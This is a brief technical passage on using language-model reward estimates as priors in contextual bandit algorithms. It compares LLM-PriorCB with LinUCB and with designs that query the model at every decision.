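*LLM-PriorCB*, a method from 2026, uses a language model to estimate rewards directly from descriptions of the situation and the available actions. It turns the estimates into a separate prior for each action, then runs an upper-confidence rule without calling the language model again. In tests on film ratings from MovieLens and on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, it had lower cumulative regret than cold-started LinUCB, language models that chose actions themselves, and the method of Alamdari and colleagues.

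Other designs query the language model at every decision. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) examines one that queries a model several times about each arm, with some randomness in the answers, to get a range of predicted rewards instead of a single estimate. The paper compares such designs with conventional bandit methods on problems that combine text and numbers. In these designs the prior is part of the model's predictions, so designers have no separate weight to reduce as real data accumulate.
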